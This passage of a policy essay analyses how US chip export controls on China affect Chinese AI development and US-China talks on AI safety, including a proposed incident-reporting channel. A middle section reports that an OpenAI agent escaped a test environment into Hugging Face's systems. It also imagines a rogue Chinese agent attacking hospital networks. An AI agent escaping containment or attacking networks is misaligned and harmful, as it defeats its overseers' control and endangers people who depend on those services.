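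Beijing gained some time by rationing Nvidia's H200 chips. In January 2026 it let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. The analyst Wendy Chang called the decision "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions in the same piece. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. That month Beijing was planning a new round of purchases, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Companies would have to explain why they could not use Chinese chips. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* called this a "middle-ground solution" that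 would ease the shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

The first H200 deliveries under case-by-case import licences came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Reuters reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

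By Da's standard, this could be a sensible precaution or an overreaction. After what happened with the H20, Chinese officials had good reason not to depend on Nvidia. But the companies that wanted the chips also understood the risk, and their government made them train models with less computing power than they could have bought.

### A drive that began before the controls

Supporters of the controls reject the idea that American pressure pushed China towards self-reliance. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and included chips in its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. American chip controls took shape only after 2019. The think tank concludes that the controls did not start China's drive for self-reliance and have made it harder to complete.

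The dates are right, and they count against the simple account that China was content to buy American chips until Washington frightened it. But they don't settle whether the controls sped up China's progress. Da claims that decoupling "catalysed" advances, meaning that it sped up progress that could have happened without it. Before the controls, the government wanted Chinese chips, but companies like Alibaba had little commercial reason to buy them because Nvidia's were better. Once those companies could no longer rely on Nvidia, Huawei gained customers that subsidies alone might not have won.

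Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. The research firm TrendForce expects them to supply nearly 80 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2026, Guancha reports, while the foreign share falls to 21 percent from 34 percent in 2025. Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, writes that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment have matured much faster than seemed likely a few years ago. But by 2026 Beijing was also keeping Nvidia out, so the market figures partly reflect China's own restrictions. Chinese chipmakers can also gain market share while China is still short of chips.

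### How far Huawei is behind

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia would each produce that year. It measured this power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2022.

| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| The same output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
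| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Memory speed of that chip, in terabytes a second | 4 (950DT version) | 8 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The peak speed of Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times that of Huawei's in 2026 and should be about 17.5 times in 2027.

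Export controls account for much of this. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the restrictions of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and another 750,000 use slower memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

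These figures exclude other Chinese chipmakers and compare only theoretical performance. Huawei compares better on memory speed per dollar, where its newest chip may equal Nvidia's, and it connects far more chips into a single system. Epoch AI also says the controls help Huawei by pushing Chinese developers onto its chips, where they find software faults that Huawei can then fix. But this process has just begun, and Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

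On this evidence, the controls have increased demand for Chinese AI chips while limiting how many China can make and how good they are. People who call American pressure a blessing are right if they mean that it gave Huawei a market, but it also leaves China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, at least for this decade.

DeepSeek's success, the first of Da's three reasons for China's confidence, owed a lot to Nvidia's H800s. According to Epoch AI, the company later tried to train another model on Huawei's chips, could not complete the training even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Its more recent switch to Huawei may go better. But if Chinese leaders take DeepSeek's early success as proof that they can already do without American chips, they will recognize the threat from US export controls too late.

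## What his account implies for managing AI risks together

Da has said far less about AI than about decoupling. In The Trialogue interview of October 2024, he listed AI, electric cars and military strength among the areas where China and the United States really compete. He said AI "could be a game changer for future economy" and that the two countries lead the world in it. He thought people on both sides exaggerated the rivalry in general, and he doubted there was much of a contest over ideology, the world order or Africa. AI is therefore one of the few areas where he accepts the competitive view, though he was talking about wealth rather than accidents or loss of control.

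According to China-US Focus, Da Wei told the Xiangshan Forum in September 2025 that technological advances and Trump's policies could still unsettle US-China relations, even though both governments were concentrating on managing risk. He may have had AI in mind, but the summary does not mention it, and neither did he in his interview at the forum. Neither source connects the chip controls with talks on AI safety, though one can infer a connection from his general arguments.

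### From unstable controls to weaker talks

Da's account implies that unstable US chip controls should make talks on AI risk harder, although he does not draw that conclusion himself. He argues that when Washington keeps changing its controls, Chinese companies and officials stop counting on the United States and eventually stop minding the bad relationship, which he calls psychological decoupling. A government in that position, he argues, will not give up much to repair the relationship. Talks on AI risk would require both governments to give something up, since each would have to admit its accidents and reveal something about how it tests its models.

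Da came close to making this point in 2023, while discussing fentanyl. Washington wanted the Chinese police to help stop the drug but had sanctioned the police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science. In a podcast that Pekingnology transcribed, Da called lifting those sanctions "kind of precondition", because a government cannot ask for help with law enforcement while it sanctions the laboratories involved.

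The same reasoning would apply if Washington sanctioned the Chinese AI developers whose accidents it wanted to hear about. Da's deputy, Xiao (2026), writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies during an argument over whether they had copied abilities from American models. The chip thresholds, by contrast, limit what every Chinese company can buy without singling one out. If the fentanyl case is a guide, sanctions on particular laboratories would harm AI talks more than the thresholds do.

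Da's comments on military talks in that podcast count against the inference. He said many Chinese hear American talk of "guardrails" as a wish to go on infringing China's interests without getting hurt, and he found this reasonable to some extent. He also expected the relationship to stay negative. But he still supported the military talks that the two presidents had just agreed to resume, since nobody wanted soldiers to die in a minor crisis. If fear of an accident can get the two militaries talking, it may also be enough to bring about talks on AI, even while interest in the wider relationship fades.

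### Reporting an accident across the fence

Da's stable fence also complicates joint safety work. He wants the two countries to cooperate outside the fence, but the most advanced AI, which is most likely to need that work, is inside it. They could still share some safety information, because the controls stop chips, machinery and some know-how, and a warning about an accident need not contain any of these.

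Xiao mentions that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Suppose that next time a Chinese company loses control of an agent, and it begins breaking into American hospital networks. The Americans see an attack coming from China and have little time to work out whether anybody ordered it. China could tell them some or all of the following.

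| What China reports | What the United States can do with it | What China gives away |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has been out of control since a certain time | Hold off from retaliating | That a Chinese company has an agent capable of this |
| The internet addresses and accounts it is using | Block it | Possibly where the company's chips are |
| The software flaw it is exploiting | Repair the flaw | A flaw that American agencies could use elsewhere |
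| Whether the company has shut it down | Decide when the emergency is over | Very little |
| Why the company's tests missed the problem | Check American models for the same problem | Some of its testing methods |
| The model itself and its training data | Reproduce the accident | The company's main asset |

The Americans could deal with the emergency without the model, its training data or any chips. To prevent the next accident, they would want to know why the tests failed, and the company could explain much of that in general terms. Kyle Chan has suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

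But the controls could discourage a company from reporting. If the agent was running on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, its internet address might help BIS find a data centre that breaks the November 2026 rule. A company that could lose much of its computing power has a good reason to leave out the location or not report at all. Washington could promise not to use accident reports to enforce export controls, but it would need to keep that promise for some time before Chinese companies believed it.

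The Americans would also have to decide whether to believe the report. A government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Detailed computer logs would make the report more credible but would reveal more about the model.

Both governments would have to send reports as well as receive them. In an essay published during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual reporting of safety incidents, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes the essay.

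### Two years without official talks

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, seven months after Washington extended the chip controls to the A800 and H800. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as polite but without concrete results. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected strongly to the chip controls. Chinese officials therefore linked the controls to the AI talks, a connection Da leaves open, but they still attended. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

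Officials did not hold another AI dialogue for 28 months. In October 2024, Da told Slezkine that the two governments had about 25 or 26 dialogues, which Kamala Harris would probably continue and Trump would probably suspend, perhaps for the first six months or year. He was right to expect a pause in the AI dialogue, but it lasted longer than he predicted. He was too pessimistic about trade, because the tariffs of April 2025 brought negotiators together within weeks.

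His forecast gives little support to the inference. He expected the break because a new president from another party would bring in new people, and he did not mention chips. The first eight months of the gap were also under Biden. Washington then loosened the chip controls twice in 2025, for the H20 and the H200, and still showed little interest in AI talks, according to Geopolitechs. If unstable controls were the main obstacle, China would probably have been the reluctant side.

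Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, four months after Washington formally approved the H200. Easier controls may have helped. But Bessent talked about the models themselves, telling CNBC that American models were improving in sudden jumps, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos. He said the two countries should keep such models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. AI Safety China reports that an essay from CICIR, Da's former employer, also cited Mythos as a sign of how quickly the risks were growing.

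This fits Da's remarks on military talks better than his account of psychological decoupling. The two governments became more interested in talking because the technology frightened them, which did not require them to want a closer relationship. Trump seemed unsure how far this could go. Asked on Fox News about guardrails, he said it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

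### Agreements while the controls tightened

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. On 20 September Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during a round of trade negotiations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

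Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", though China's foreign ministry continued to call it AI.

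The resulting agreement lacked detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each government would tell the other. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it. Bessent gave more detail in a speech that month. According to ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he wanted the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, but did not commit to slowing AI down.

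BIS published its rule on data centres abroad on 16 November, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, with AI on the agenda. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that a human being must be involved in any major military operation, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but the report mentions neither a military agreement nor the separate session of the AI dialogue that the White House had promised by November.

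These events count against the strong version of the inference, that controls prevent AI talks. Washington kept the controls throughout and tightened them just before Shenzhen, and the presidents still discussed AI. The weaker version, that controls make the talks less ambitious, is harder to test because the poor results have other explanations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios would presumably object to a binding agreement even without chip controls.

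Shenzhen is also an easier test than it looks. Trump was already going there for a regional summit, and cancelling a presidential meeting over one BIS rule would have been a drastic step. By then Beijing was blocking many Nvidia purchases itself, so it had less to lose from tighter American rules. Chinese engineers starting to say less at technical meetings would be stronger evidence, as would a Chinese company having an accident and its government not using the channel.

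The 2026 talks also use a different channel from the Geneva talks. In 2024 the US National Security Council and State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. China's commerce ministry describes the September talks as the first on AI under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He therefore handle AI safety together with tariffs. This gives AI safety two powerful sponsors, but it also makes it easier for either side to use the issue as a bargaining chip, or to drop it if the trade talks fail. The tariff truce is due to come up again when Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December. If they fall out over tariffs, the AI dialogue will test Da's argument better than it did in Shenzhen.

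### The experts who kept talking

CISS and Brookings were holding AI talks while the two governments were not. Their Track II dialogue on AI and international security began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, or about one every six months, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It continued after the October 2022 rules and met under both Trump and Biden. The two institutes have also published research reports, including three on AI terminology. Shared terms matter because two governments that mean different things by an "incident" could easily miss a warning.

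The dialogue shows that scholars and retired officials can discuss AI risks despite chip controls. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the participants cannot commit them to anything. Xiao calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap," meaning that companies and universities understand the most advanced models best, but governments have the power to act in a crisis. She also says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry that taking part could limit their travel later.

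Xiao comes much closer than Da to linking the controls with the talks. She wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, a modest request that Washington ignored in November. She also criticises Beijing, which in her view has not said publicly what it wants from the talks and has let the Americans set much of the agenda. She would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, because both governments fear it. She would also start by having the relevant agencies name contact points, which could later grow into a proper crisis channel. In a May 2026 essay, she warned that treating technology too much as a security issue deepens mistrust. Da makes a similar argument about security in general, but Xiao applies it to AI.

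Her colleague Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, builds on the 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to examine each stage of deployment and decision-making to find where AI is too dangerous. They could also persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, and extend it to other strategic weapons. The agreement Bessent described after Shenzhen is broader, covering all major military operations, but it settles much less of the detail Sun wants, such as what a human must do before an attack can go ahead.

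Sun hopes that working on shared risks will lead the two countries to see each other as "co-risk bearers" and not only as competitors. Da's argument suggests a less hopeful possibility that might still be good enough, in which officials run a useful accident channel for years without feeling any warmer towards each other.

### Offering chips for a safety agreement

The May 2026 agreement started an argument in the United States about whether to use the export controls in bargaining with China. Domino Theory reports the main positions. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the controls in return for an AI safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says they did not stop China from building powerful AI. Triolo does not propose this trade, but he thinks tighter controls would antagonise China and make technical talks on safety harder.

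Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration and is now at the same council as Mallaby, wants both a narrow safety dialogue and tighter controls. He suspects that China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions. With a larger lead, the United States could work out the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic supports tighter controls because it expects that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and both governments will be afraid to regulate. Bessent also thinks the American lead helps, and said the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

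The argument for a lead depends on what Americans do with the extra time. A company that is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals can spend six months on safety tests and still stay ahead of them. But it also has American rivals. Bessent himself described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in May as making big jumps within months of one another, and that race would continue even if China had no chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, although this doesn't make its argument wrong.

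Mallaby's bargain has a different weakness. China could stop reporting accidents at any time, but the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered. Washington could reduce this risk by releasing chips in stages, each after China had taken a step that outsiders could check. Such a schedule would suit Da only if both sides stuck to it. Otherwise the controls would change with every round of negotiations, creating the uncertainty he complains about. His argument suggests keeping the controls steady and out of the safety talks, although he has not said so.

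The bargain may also have become harder to make. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. Beijing would probably not give up much on safety for chips it is already rationing. It would be more interested in high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking tools, but those could help China make more of its own AI chips. American officials would then be giving up much of the lead that McGuire and Anthropic want to protect.
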